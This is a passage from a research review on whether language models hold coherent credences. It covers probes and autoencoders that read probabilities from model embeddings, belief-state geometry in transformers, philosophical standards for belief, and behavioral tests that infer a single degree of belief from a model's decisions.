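| None | 28.2% | – |
| Strongest push towards high confidence | 7.0% | 53.7% |

The steered figures are averages over experiments at layers 30 to 40 on 500 new questions. The direction clearly affects whether the model answers, but the researchers defined it partly by the probability of declining, so it may represent willingness to answer rather than belief that the answer is right.

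Their analysis of the mechanism does not settle this. They attribute 67.1% of the effect to a shift of probability from the declining option to the real answers, and 26.2% to a change in how readily the model declines at a given level of confidence. But the program always picks the most probable option, so shifting probability away from declining reduces refusals almost by definition.

Measuring confidence before the model has the option to decline avoids this circularity. When the calibrated confidence of OpenAI's GPT-4o on a question was 0.1 higher, the model was about 12 percentage points less likely to decline that question later. In all four models tested, stated confidence also helped predict whether the model declined, even after accounting for calibrated confidence. These are correlations, but they fit the view that something like confidence guides the choice. Zhu and colleagues have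 no comparable evidence that Gemma uses the quantity they recovered.

### Reading a whole distribution

Piskorz and colleagues came closer to event probabilities by training probes to predict the quantiles of the number that Llama-2-7B would write next. If the 0.95 quantile is 12, the model writes a number below 12 with probability 0.95. The probes therefore find an event that has a chosen probability, which reverses the usual task of estimating the probability of a chosen event.

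For the 0.95 quantile, the training loss is 0.95 for each unit by which a sampled number exceeds the estimate, and 0.05 for each unit by which it falls short. Raising the estimate slightly therefore reduces the loss by 0.95 per unit for every sample above it and increases the loss by 0.05 per unit for every sample below it. These changes cancel out when 5% of the samples lie above the estimate, which makes the estimate the 0.95 quantile.

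The probes estimated seven quantiles at once. On synthetic series like those in training, intervals meant to contain 50% of the model's sampled numbers contained 48% to 53%, and intervals meant to contain 90% contained about 91%. But when the researchers applied probes trained on synthetic series to real ones, the 90% intervals contained only 68% of the samples. Training on other real datasets raised this to 82%.

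The probe for the mean predicted the true next number in a series about as accurately as an average of 20 to 25 sampled answers. It was no better than an average of 100, with a squared error of 0.0562 compared with 0.0555. The probe thus gave the benefit of repeated sampling from one pass through the model, but it did not uncover a better prediction than sampling gives. This fits the suggestion that recovering probabilities from Gemma's embeddings mostly removes sampling noise.

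The method does not guarantee that the quantiles are coherent with each other. Each has a separate output, so the estimated median could fall below the estimated 0.25 quantile. That would violate monotonicity, because any value below the smaller number is also below the larger one. The main results concern coverage and include no check for such crossings.

### Why next-token prediction favors such information

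Training gives models a reason to represent probabilities even though nobody asks for them. Zhang, Li and Griffiths (2024), in *What Should Embeddings Embed?*, start from the idea of a predictive sufficient statistic, a summary s of the past that predicts the next item as well as the whole past does:

p(next item | everything so far) = p(next item | s)

A model that computes its predictions from an embedding can predict perfectly only if the embedding contains such a summary. The paper identifies the summary in three kinds of data:

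- **The order of the items does not matter.** For tosses of a coin of unknown bias, the numbers of heads and tails are enough. If every bias is equally likely at first, 7 heads in 10 tosses give the next toss a probability of (7 + 1)/(10 + 2) = 0.667 of landing heads.
- **A hidden state changes over time and influences each item.** The summary is the set of probabilities of the possible states, given the items so far.
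- **One of several known processes produces all the items.** The summary is the set of probabilities of the processes.

As an example of the last case, suppose a die is equally likely to be fair or loaded, and the loaded die shows a 5 half the time. The first roll is a 5. The probability that the die is fair and shows a 5 is 1/2 × 1/6 = 1/12, and the probability that it is loaded and shows a 5 is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Dividing each by their sum, 1/3, gives 0.25 for fair and 0.75 for loaded. The probability that the next roll is a 5 is 0.25 × 1/6 + 0.75 × 1/2 ≈ 0.417. Someone who remembers only the pair 0.25 and 0.75 can predict later rolls as well as someone who remembers every roll so far.

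Zhang and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on data of all three kinds and recovered the expected summaries with simple probes. For sequences whose order does not matter, the probes also worked on data whose distribution differed noticeably from that of the training data. The vector at the tenth item encoded that item exactly but the previous nine only roughly, so the networks were not simply storing the sequence. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), who include Zhu and Griffiths of the dice study, extended the work to large language models in the journal version. They found that embeddings encode the mixture of topics that a standard statistical topic model infers for a document.

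The argument has limits when applied to dice questions. It describes a perfect predictor and covers only information that helps predict text. The odds of a dice total help with this only to the extent that what people write depends on them. The argument also does not determine how a network must store the information, so a simple probe could miss it.

### Belief states as points in a triangle

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested the case where the hidden state changes. They generated sequences of the letters A, B and C from a hidden Markov model with three hidden states. This process moves at random among the states and emits a letter at each move. An observer who knows the rules but sees only the letters can assign each state a probability. These three probabilities define a point in a triangle, where each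 corner represents certainty about one state and the center represents equal probabilities.

Each new letter x moves the point according to Bayes' rule:

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾)

Here η is the row of current probabilities, and T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table that gives, for each pair of states, the probability of moving from the first to the second while emitting x. The product ηT⁽ˣ⁾ contains the probability of seeing x and ending in each state, like the 1/12 and 1/4 in the die example. Dividing these by their sum gives the probability of each state given x. For this process, the points for all possible sequences form a fractal.

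The researchers trained a small transformer to predict the next letter and gave it no information about the hidden states. They then fitted a linear regression from its final-layer vectors, which have 64 numbers each, to the observer's three probabilities. The regression reproduced the fractal, even when they fitted it to 20% of the sequences and tested it on the rest.

In a second process, some different beliefs give the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for later ones. Distances between the vectors matched distances between the beliefs (R² = 0.95) much better than they matched distances between the next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). So the network had kept more information than predicting the next token requires. The researchers found the full pattern only by combining the vectors from all layers. An extraction from one layer, like the one on dice, could therefore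 miss information spread across layers.

### Why the three probabilities sum to 1

The probabilities read off the triangle sum to 1 because they come from a linear regression with a constant term. The regression fits the three probabilities separately, and adding the three fits gives the same result as fitting their sum. That sum is 1 for every training example, so the best fit is the constant 1. The three outputs therefore sum to 1 for any vector, including one filled with random numbers.

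In a control, Shai and colleagues assigned the beliefs to the wrong sequences and repeated the regression. Every output collapsed to the center of the triangle. These outputs still sum to 1, but they contain no information about the sequence, like answers of 0.5 to every question about dice. The evidence for belief states is the match to the fractal, which the regression could not produce from unrelated vectors.

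Additivity also holds automatically, since the probability of "state 1 or state 2" is by definition the sum of two outputs. But a linear regression can violate non-negativity by producing values below 0. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by ending their probe for sets of probabilities with a softmax, the function that also turns logits into token probabilities. It makes all the outputs positive and makes them sum to 1.

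Intermediate values inside a network can sum to 1 without being probabilities, because some of them can be negative. Bayes' rule processes letters one after another, but the attention mechanism, which moves information between tokens, handles them in parallel. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) found that attention approximates the rule by starting from the long-run probability of each state and adding a separate correction for each earlier letter. Each correction sums to zero, so the total stays at 1, but individual values can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. For example, if three states start at one-third each, and three letters each add 0.3 to the first state and subtract 0.15 from each of the other two, the result is 1.233, −0.117 and −0.117. In the networks they studied, the step after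 attention turned such values into close approximations of the correct probabilities.

Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, trained ordinary networks on sequences that no hidden Markov model with finitely many states can generate. For one process, the networks' vectors matched points in a disc rather than a triangle. The disc is a slice of the sphere that physicists use to describe the state of a quantum bit. The networks ran on conventional hardware, and their predictions for future tokens were still ordinary probabilities. But the coordinates in the disc are not probabilities of distinct possibilities and need not sum to 1.

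Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, combined five processes into one stream of tokens. Tracking every combination of the processes' hidden states would take 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately takes 10. The trained networks used about 10. Even when the processes were related in ways that separate tracking could not capture, the networks first learned separate representations and added dimensions later.

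Such a shortcut can be coherent and still give wrong probabilities for combined events. If two coins always land the same way, tracking them separately gives each a 0.5 chance of heads and gives "both heads" a probability of 0.25, when the correct value is 0.5. A test of the complement rule alone would not detect this error.

### From toy data to ordinary text

The processes in the 2024 experiments had three to five hidden states and two or three tokens, compared with more than 50,000 tokens in a typical language model. Shai and colleagues point out that the beliefs needed for natural language would have far more dimensions than a model's vectors, so the model would have to compress them. For ordinary text, nobody knows the true hidden states, so researchers cannot calculate the correct beliefs to compare with the model's.

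One compromise is to give a real language model an artificial task. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next one closely matched that distribution. The model's vectors lay along one curve as the mean varied and another as the spread varied.

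The curvature matters when looking for a single direction. When the researchers moved the vectors in a straight line from a mean of 300 towards a mean of 700, the model's distribution became much too wide along the way. Following the curve kept the distribution's shape closer to the target. Unlike a linear probe, the nonlinear encoder that Zhu and colleagues trained could follow such a curve.

In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) put a known hidden state into fairly normal prose. While Gemma-2-2B wrote, a program nudged the model's vectors along one of eight directions arranged in a ring, with a 5% chance at each token of moving to a neighboring direction. Jerpelea then trained a new 110-million-parameter model on the text and compared the new model's vectors with the beliefs of an ideal observer who knew the whole setup.

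| Source of the estimate | Variance in ideal beliefs explained | Correct direction identified |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal observer | 100% | 76.2% |
| Probe on the model trained on the ring | 49% | 57.7% |
| Probe on a model trained with jumps to any direction | 41% | 52% |

Guessing would identify the correct direction 12.5% of the time, so the model had learned a lot about the hidden state. But most of its accuracy does not depend on having learned how the state moves. The model in the last row saw the same eight directions without the ring and did almost as well on the same documents. Before the first change of direction, when learning the ring could not help, the two models were indistinguishable. The difference of 8 percentage points is therefore the best evidence that the first model combined earlier beliefs with new text, as Bayes' rule requires. Belief tracking carries over to something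 like real prose, but less exactly than the fractal experiments might suggest.

Only one of these studies, Levinson's *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), searched a large model's representation of ordinary text for belief triangles. It examined Gemma-2-9B, whose instruction-tuned version answered the dice questions. The method groups related features of the vectors and checks whether their values fill a triangle or its equivalent in more dimensions. Because a triangle can also appear when separate features merely cover different regions of it, Levinson tested whether the position in the triangle predicts the next token better than the best single feature does.

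Of 13 candidate groups, 5 passed this test either near the corners, where one possibility dominates, or in the interior, where a belief would be divided among several. None of the 3 groups built from randomly chosen features passed. Levinson could also steer the text most successfully in one of the 5, which seems to concern grammatical person. But that group passed only near the corners, and in the interior its position predicted worse than a single feature did. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary. The candidates also concern matters such as grammar and style, which are very different from the probability of a dice total.

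### Coherence within one prompt and between prompts

None of these studies reports testing whether probabilities are coherent across separate questions about related events. Where the probabilities are coherent, it is usually because of how the researchers defined or extracted them.

| Study | Quantity read from the vectors | Source of any coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Sarfati and colleagues (forecasts), Kale | Chance that an answer is correct | None imposed; one number per answer |
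| Kumaran and colleagues | Confidence in the chosen option | All options' probabilities come from one softmax |
| Piskorz and colleagues | Quantiles of the next number | None; quantiles could cross |
| Zhang and colleagues | Probabilities of states or processes | Softmax in the probe |
| Shai and colleagues (2024), Jerpelea | Probabilities of hidden states | Regression onto values that sum to 1 |
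| Sarfati and colleagues (number lists) | Mean of a distribution | Softmax over the possible means |
| Levinson | Position in a triangle | Coordinates sum to 1 by definition |

A forecasting probe could provide a real test, because neither the probe nor its training would force its estimates to sum to 1. Researchers could name each candidate in an election in a separate prompt, use the probe to estimate the chance that this answer is correct, and add up the estimates.

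The theory of predictive summaries does not guarantee that result either. It implies that a perfect predictor's beliefs are coherent after a given text, but two questions are two different texts, and Dragonevskiy's example of two authors shows that its beliefs can change with the wording. Zhu and colleagues did find low incoherence across separate prompts about new dice, although their training favored it.

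## What would make a recovered number the model's credence

Coherence and accuracy do not settle whether a recovered probability is a credence that Gemma holds. That also depends on what one requires of a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards for calling something inside a language model belief-like:

- Accuracy: the decoded beliefs are mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer. Credences should do well under a scoring rule such as the Brier score.
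- Coherence: the decoded credences obey the axioms of probability, extend to combinations such as "A and B", and stay the same when a sentence is reworded.
- Uniformity: the same decoding method works across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers.
- Use: the model relies on the representation, in the way one relies on a belief, to determine what it writes.

All four come in degrees. Accuracy alone is not enough because researchers can test it only on settled facts, where truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein re-examined probes that other researchers had trained only for accuracy. When they added sentences containing "not" to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

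Coherence alone is not enough to make a recovered number the model's credence, because properties other than truth also obey the rules of logic. "Believed by most Westerners" roughly obeys them, and Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that testing more varied sentences would rule out every such property.

Neither uniformity nor use is sufficient by itself either. One could decode the length of a sentence in the same way for every topic, and a model uses the difference between singular and plural to choose "is" or "are", but neither is a belief.

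### The dice result against the four standards

The recovered probabilities were about as accurate as Gemma's written answers. Squared distance from the true probability is a suitable measure of this. If an event has true probability q, the expected Brier penalty for a credence p is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term does not depend on p, so the credence with the smaller squared error also has the smaller expected penalty.

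The choice of questions is less suitable. Herrmann and Levinstein compare the task to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language, where one starts with talk about rain rather than monetary policy. We shouldn't expect Gemma to represent accurately, without calculating, how likely four 10-sided dice are to total more than 25, so the recovered number could be a credence even if it scored poorly on such questions. Questions about single dice and coins would be fairer, although their wording reveals much of the answer.

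Training pushed the encoder towards satisfying the complement rule, and it largely did so on new dice. Zhu and colleagues do not report whether it satisfies the other rules, or whether "more than 3" and "at least 4" get the same probability.

The evidence for uniformity comes only from questions about dice, which varied the number of dice and sides. Someone could run the trained encoder, unchanged, on questions about playing cards or the weather and check whether the complement rule holds there, without knowing any true probabilities. But this check would miss a failure in which high values meant "likely" for dice and "unlikely" for weather. The sums would still be 1, but Herrmann and Levinstein would count this as two decoding methods.

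Zhu and colleagues did not test whether the model uses the recovered number. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) reports nearly the opposite pattern for internal representations of emotion. Its evidence is strongest for use and only partial for coherence, and it finds nothing that corresponds to accuracy.

### From extracted probabilities to credences

To get from "coherent probabilities can be extracted" to "the model has coherent credences", one has to accept five premises:

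1. The encoder gives an event and its complement numbers that sum to about 1.
2. The numbers also satisfy the other rules of probability.
3. They track how likely the event is, not some other feature that reverses under negation.
4. The language model worked out this likelihood, and the encoder only read it.
5. The model treats it as its own degree of confidence in the event.

The sums are the best supported of these because they stayed close to 1 on dice the encoder had not seen. But probabilities close to 0.5 can also produce a low incoherence score.

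Satisfying the complement rule does not guarantee that the recovered numbers satisfy the other rules of probability. This gap in the argument is the easiest to close, because researchers could test additivity with the existing encoder.

The correlation with the true odds is evidence that the numbers track likelihood. But part of that correlation could come from the difference in wording between "equal to" and "other than", and nobody has repeated the experiment with random distractors like "Banana" and "Shed".

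The premise about confidence is the hardest to establish. Keeling and Street point out that a probe could predict truth better than chance even if the model had only desires, as long as the strength of those desires correlated with truth. They add that a representation could resemble belief without resembling credence, which pairs a proposition with a degree of confidence.

Dice questions raise a version of this problem because they ask for a probability. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes believing with 99% credence that Paris is in France from believing that there is a 99% chance that Paris is in France. Someone who is certain that the chance of rolling a 5 is one in six has 100% credence in that claim, and the one in six is part of what they believe. A number recovered from Gemma's embedding could be part of the content of such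 a belief, or it could be the answer that Gemma is about to write.

Information can also be present in a model without guiding what it does. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, had OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b move through a grid containing a key and a locked door. Before the model reasoned, probes identified with 100% accuracy whether it was carrying the key, even in situations left out of their training. Yet editing representations that were easy to decode while the model reasoned gave only limited control over its next move. Swapping in the reasoning text from a different decision changed the move much more reliably.

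### An encoder that does the arithmetic

The remaining premise, that the language model worked out the likelihood, fails if the encoder did the work. Suppose that Gemma's embedding records only what the question says: one roll, six sides, the number 4 and the words "greater than". With n sides and the number k, the log-odds of rolling more than k are

ln((n − k)/k)

The log-odds here are ln(2/4), or −0.693. For "at most 4", they are +0.693. An encoder that applied this formula, and reversed the sign for "at most", would return accurate and perfectly coherent probabilities even if Gemma had never computed any odds.

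The encoder is large enough to do such a calculation, since a single layer with 3,584 inputs and as many outputs has almost 13 million weights. The embeddings also contain information the calculation needs, because the VAE's other variables predict the type of comparison and the number asked about. Those variables barely predict the number of sides, but the embeddings could still have contained it without the encoder including it in its output.

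One reason to doubt this explanation is that the VAE was trained only to compress embeddings and predict those of complements, not to give correct odds. Training a probe on true probabilities, by contrast, directly rewards learning the formula. The VAE might still have learned something cruder. On a six-sided die, for example, a score of 3 − k for "greater than k" and k − 3 for "at most k" changes sign when the event is negated and rises with the odds.

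Errors shared by the recovered probabilities and Gemma's written answers are better evidence. An encoder that did its own arithmetic would be unlikely to repeat Gemma's mistakes unless both used the same shortcut. Shared errors also bear on whether the number represents anything for Gemma. Harding, whose criteria Herrmann and Levinstein discuss, requires that a representation can be wrong, and a number that reproduces Gemma's misjudgments meets that condition.

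So the encoder probably extracts something that Gemma computed, though this may only be the answer Gemma is about to give. The evidence is weaker for Llama, because its recovered probabilities agree much less with the ones it writes.

A direct test would be to train the same kind of VAE on a list of each question's features (rolls, sides, number and comparison) instead of the embeddings. If its first variable correlated equally well with the true odds, the original correlation would be no evidence that Gemma calculates the odds.

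### Beliefs as whatever predicts behavior

The arguments so far treat credences as something inside the model. This is the view that Keeling and Street call mentalism, on which credences are real mental states that, together with an agent's goals, cause its actions. On the behaviorist view, credences are quantities that an observer derives from an agent's choices. A related position in recent philosophy is that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it has them and is rational.

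Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested how well a single degree of belief predicts what language models do. They used 500 cases in each of three domains:

- whether a patient has chronic kidney disease
- whether a certain player in the party game Werewolf is secretly a werewolf
- which of two versions of a social-science survey experiment produces the higher average result

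They gave each of nine models 16 prompts about every case: one for a numerical probability, two for a choice among five levels of likelihood, and 13 for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient.

Their statistical model assumes that one hidden number z, between 0 and 1, lies behind all 16 responses to a case. For each type of decision j, it sets

log-odds of choosing "yes" = αⱼ + βⱼ × (log-odds of z)

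The constants αⱼ and βⱼ are the same for every case in a domain, and βⱼ must be positive, so a higher z always makes "yes" more likely. The written probability must equal z on average, which fixes the scale. Smolin and Wilder estimated the constants on some cases. On new cases, they used z inferred from the three likelihood answers to predict the 13 decisions, and z inferred from the decisions to predict the likelihood answers.

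They measured success by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5. The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and weaker ones scored much lower. Allowing two hidden numbers per case did not improve the predictions.

For the best models, the written probability alone gave over 90% of the predictive value of all the other responses together. Smolin and Wilder measure predictive value as the amount by which concordance exceeds 0.5. For example, if concordance were 0.90 for all the responses together and 0.87 for the written probability alone, the share would be 0.37/0.40, or 92.5%.

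Mentalists and behaviorists both expect credences to help explain behavior. In the best models, the written number already explains most of the behavior that any single number can, which leaves little room for a truer credence hidden behind it. Herrmann and Levinstein doubted that researchers could find stable beliefs from behavior alone, partly because nobody can pay a model for good forecasts. That doubt now looks too strong for the best models in these three domains.

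The result does not carry over directly to Gemma-2-9b, which was not among the nine models. Written probabilities were a much poorer summary for weak models, so there may still be something to recover from those models. The prompts also asked for reasoning before each answer, while Zhu and colleagues asked Gemma for an immediate judgment. A fair test would check whether the recovered probability predicts Gemma's decisions about bets on dice better than Gemma's written probability does.

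A model's answers can fit one hidden number and still violate the probability axioms. Smolin and Wilder asked about one event in each case and never about its complement. Suppose a model answers all 16 prompts as if the patient has a 0.7 chance of kidney disease, then answers 16 matching questions about the patient *not* having the disease as if the chance of no disease is 0.6. One number predicts each set of answers perfectly, but the two numbers sum to 1.3 rather than 1. Adding those 16 questions to the experiment would test whether beliefs inferred from behavior obey the complement rule.

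A single number can predict a model's decisions even when no single probability would justify them all. Some of the prompts describe the same choice in three ways. One says to screen the patient if the chance of disease is at least 20%. Another offers a bet that wins 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise, which is favorable when 4p > 1 − p, or p > 0.2. The third penalizes a missed case four times as heavily as a needless screening. The strongest models came closest to using the same threshold for all three, while weaker models often bet only at a higher probability. The weaker models' decisions still varied with z, but they did not fit one consistent probability scale.

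### Whether coherence is a fair demand

Hofweber and colleagues ask whether models have any obligation to be coherent. They distinguish being irrational from being arational. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because they fall short of a standard of rationality, while a toaster is arational because no such standard applies to it.

Their answer depends on how the model was trained. A false belief is defective because it is false, but someone who isn't a head chef can imagine being one without making a mistake. A model trained only to continue text succeeds when its output matches the text, whether or not the text is true. If the text contradicts itself often enough, such a model may give both a statement and its negation values above 0.5 and still succeed at what it was trained to do.

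Further training that rewards truthful answers can give the model's internal states the aim of being true, in which case the accuracy argument for coherence applies. The dice study used a version of Gemma tuned to follow instructions, so it is fair to demand coherence from it to the extent that this tuning rewarded truthfulness.

Even for a model like that, incoherence is hard to interpret, because it could be a failure of rationality or the result of learning contradictory text well. To distinguish the two, Hofweber and colleagues propose training models from scratch on text with a controlled amount of contradiction.

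Hofweber and colleagues also offer a definition of credence that does not assume coherence. The model is asked whether a statement is true, and its credence is the total probability of all the ways it might agree, divided by the total probability of agreeing or disagreeing. If agreement has probability 0.6, disagreement 0.2 and evasive replies 0.2, the credence is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. Like other measures based on answer tokens, this one suits factual questions better than questions about dice. It deliberately leaves out the complement rule, which they regard as a standard that credences should meet but can violate.

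If they are right, imposing the complement rule could hide what researchers want to measure. Suppose Gemma's credences really are 0.3 for "a 5" and 0.9 for "not a 5". A correct measurement would return those numbers, while an encoder that returned 0.2 and 0.8 would have improved Gemma's credences instead of measuring them.

Herrmann and Levinstein make coherence part of what counts as a belief, which gives more support to the approach of Zhu and colleagues. They cite the philosopher Donald Davidson, who held that isolated attitudes that don't fit together would not be beliefs. But Herrmann and Levinstein require only enough coherence, and accept that people have beliefs without being perfectly coherent. People's probabilities in the 2020 election study were further from summing to 1 than Gemma's written answers about the test dice, so incoherence alone is no reason to deny that those answers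 express Gemma's credences.

### Whether there is one number to find

Anyone looking for a model's credence in an event assumes that the model has exactly one. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) give reasons for caution about this assumption in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*. They trained probes on 12 open-weight models to classify statements about cities, medicines and word meanings as true, false or neither. They then trained further probes on conditional statements of the form "Given x, P" and checked whether the resulting probabilities were consistent with one another.

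In every model and domain, at most 0.21% of the pairs were exactly coherent. But the probabilities typically needed only small changes to reach the nearest coherent set: 0.015 each for statements about cities, 0.052 for medicines and 0.062 for word meanings. The training labels for the conditionals followed consistent logical rules, which may partly explain this near-coherence.

Dies and colleagues used these probabilities to measure how well each belief holds up when conditioned on other statements the model does not reject. Two ways of estimating the conditional probabilities ranked beliefs similarly but gave different absolute scores, and the choice of probe also affected the results. Dies and colleagues therefore treat even calibrated probe outputs as estimates of how strongly a model's representations support a statement, not as observations of "a uniquely defined latent credence distribution".

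The dice probabilities have the same weakness, because their values depend on the chosen temperature. If three equally defensible methods gave 0.17, 0.25 and 0.31 for "a 5", there might be no fact about Gemma that made one of them its credence. Its ranking of events could still be real.

A model's credence may also change while it is working on an answer. Smolin and Wilder had two models write several separate passages of reasoning about the same case, then sampled several probabilities after each passage. The choice of passage typically explained about half of the variation in the probabilities for a case, so these credences depend partly on the particular run, not just on the model's weights. The dice embeddings come from the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, so at best they capture Gemma's initial credence.

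### An intervention to test use

Zhu and colleagues suggest editing a network's activity through the learned variables to see whether its written probabilities become more coherent. A similar experiment could test whether Gemma uses the recovered number as a credence:

1. Give Gemma the question about rolling a 5 and take the embedding e at the last token of a middle layer.
2. Encode e and move the first variable from −1.6 to −0.4, which changes the recovered probability from 0.17 to 0.40. Leave the other nine variables alone.
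3. Decode the original code and the altered one, and add the difference between the two results to e. Replacing e with the decoded vector would throw away everything that ten numbers cannot hold.
4. Put the edited embedding back and continue the conversation in two separate ways, asking once for the probability of a 5 and once for the probability of any other number.

The effect of an edit depends on the layer. An edit to the final layer's vector can change only the first token of the reply, because later tokens draw on vectors from earlier layers. Almost every probability starts with "0", so this edit would have little effect on the number. An edit at layer 19, where the recovered variable already follows Gemma's written answers closely, could influence every later token. Researchers would first have to check which sign means "likely" at that layer.

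Because a single edit precedes both questions, the pair of answers can distinguish between several explanations. These numbers are invented to show the patterns.

| What the variable holds | Answer for "a 5" | Answer for "not a 5" |
|---|---|---|
| A credence that the model uses | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Only the answer planned for the event | 0.40 | 0.83 |
| A tendency to write high numbers | 0.40 | 0.95 |
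| Information that the model does not use | 0.17 | 0.83 |

Completely reversing the variable's sign would be a poor test, because the decoder was trained to turn the reversed code into the embedding of the complementary question. Gemma might then output 0.83 simply because it had received the vector for a different question. Smaller changes reduce this risk. Researchers could also check for it by asking Gemma afterwards which event the original question concerned.

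A credence should affect the model's choices as well as the probabilities it writes. A bet that wins 2 points on a 5 and loses 1 point otherwise is favorable when the chance of a 5 exceeds one-third. Raising the variable from 0.17 to 0.40 on the probability scale should therefore make Gemma more willing to accept the bet. Such a bet would also help separate confidence in the event from a general willingness to answer, which the steering experiments on Gemma 3 did not do.

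The experiment would need a control because the encoder and decoder are non-linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the map between them can be any non-linear function. They demonstrated this on language models with random weights, which could not do the task. When they used trained, flexible maps to exchange parts of the models' internal states between inputs, the outputs matched the algorithm's predictions 100% of the time.

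The VAE is less open to this problem because its training does not use Gemma's answers. Even so, researchers should train a second VAE on questions paired at random instead of with their complements, and use it to make edits of the same size. If those edits also moved the two answers in opposite directions, the original result would be weak evidence that Gemma uses a credence.

If the edit had no effect, that might be because Gemma recomputed the odds from the words of the question, which remain available to later tokens. Editing the vectors at several tokens and layers at once would make that less likely.
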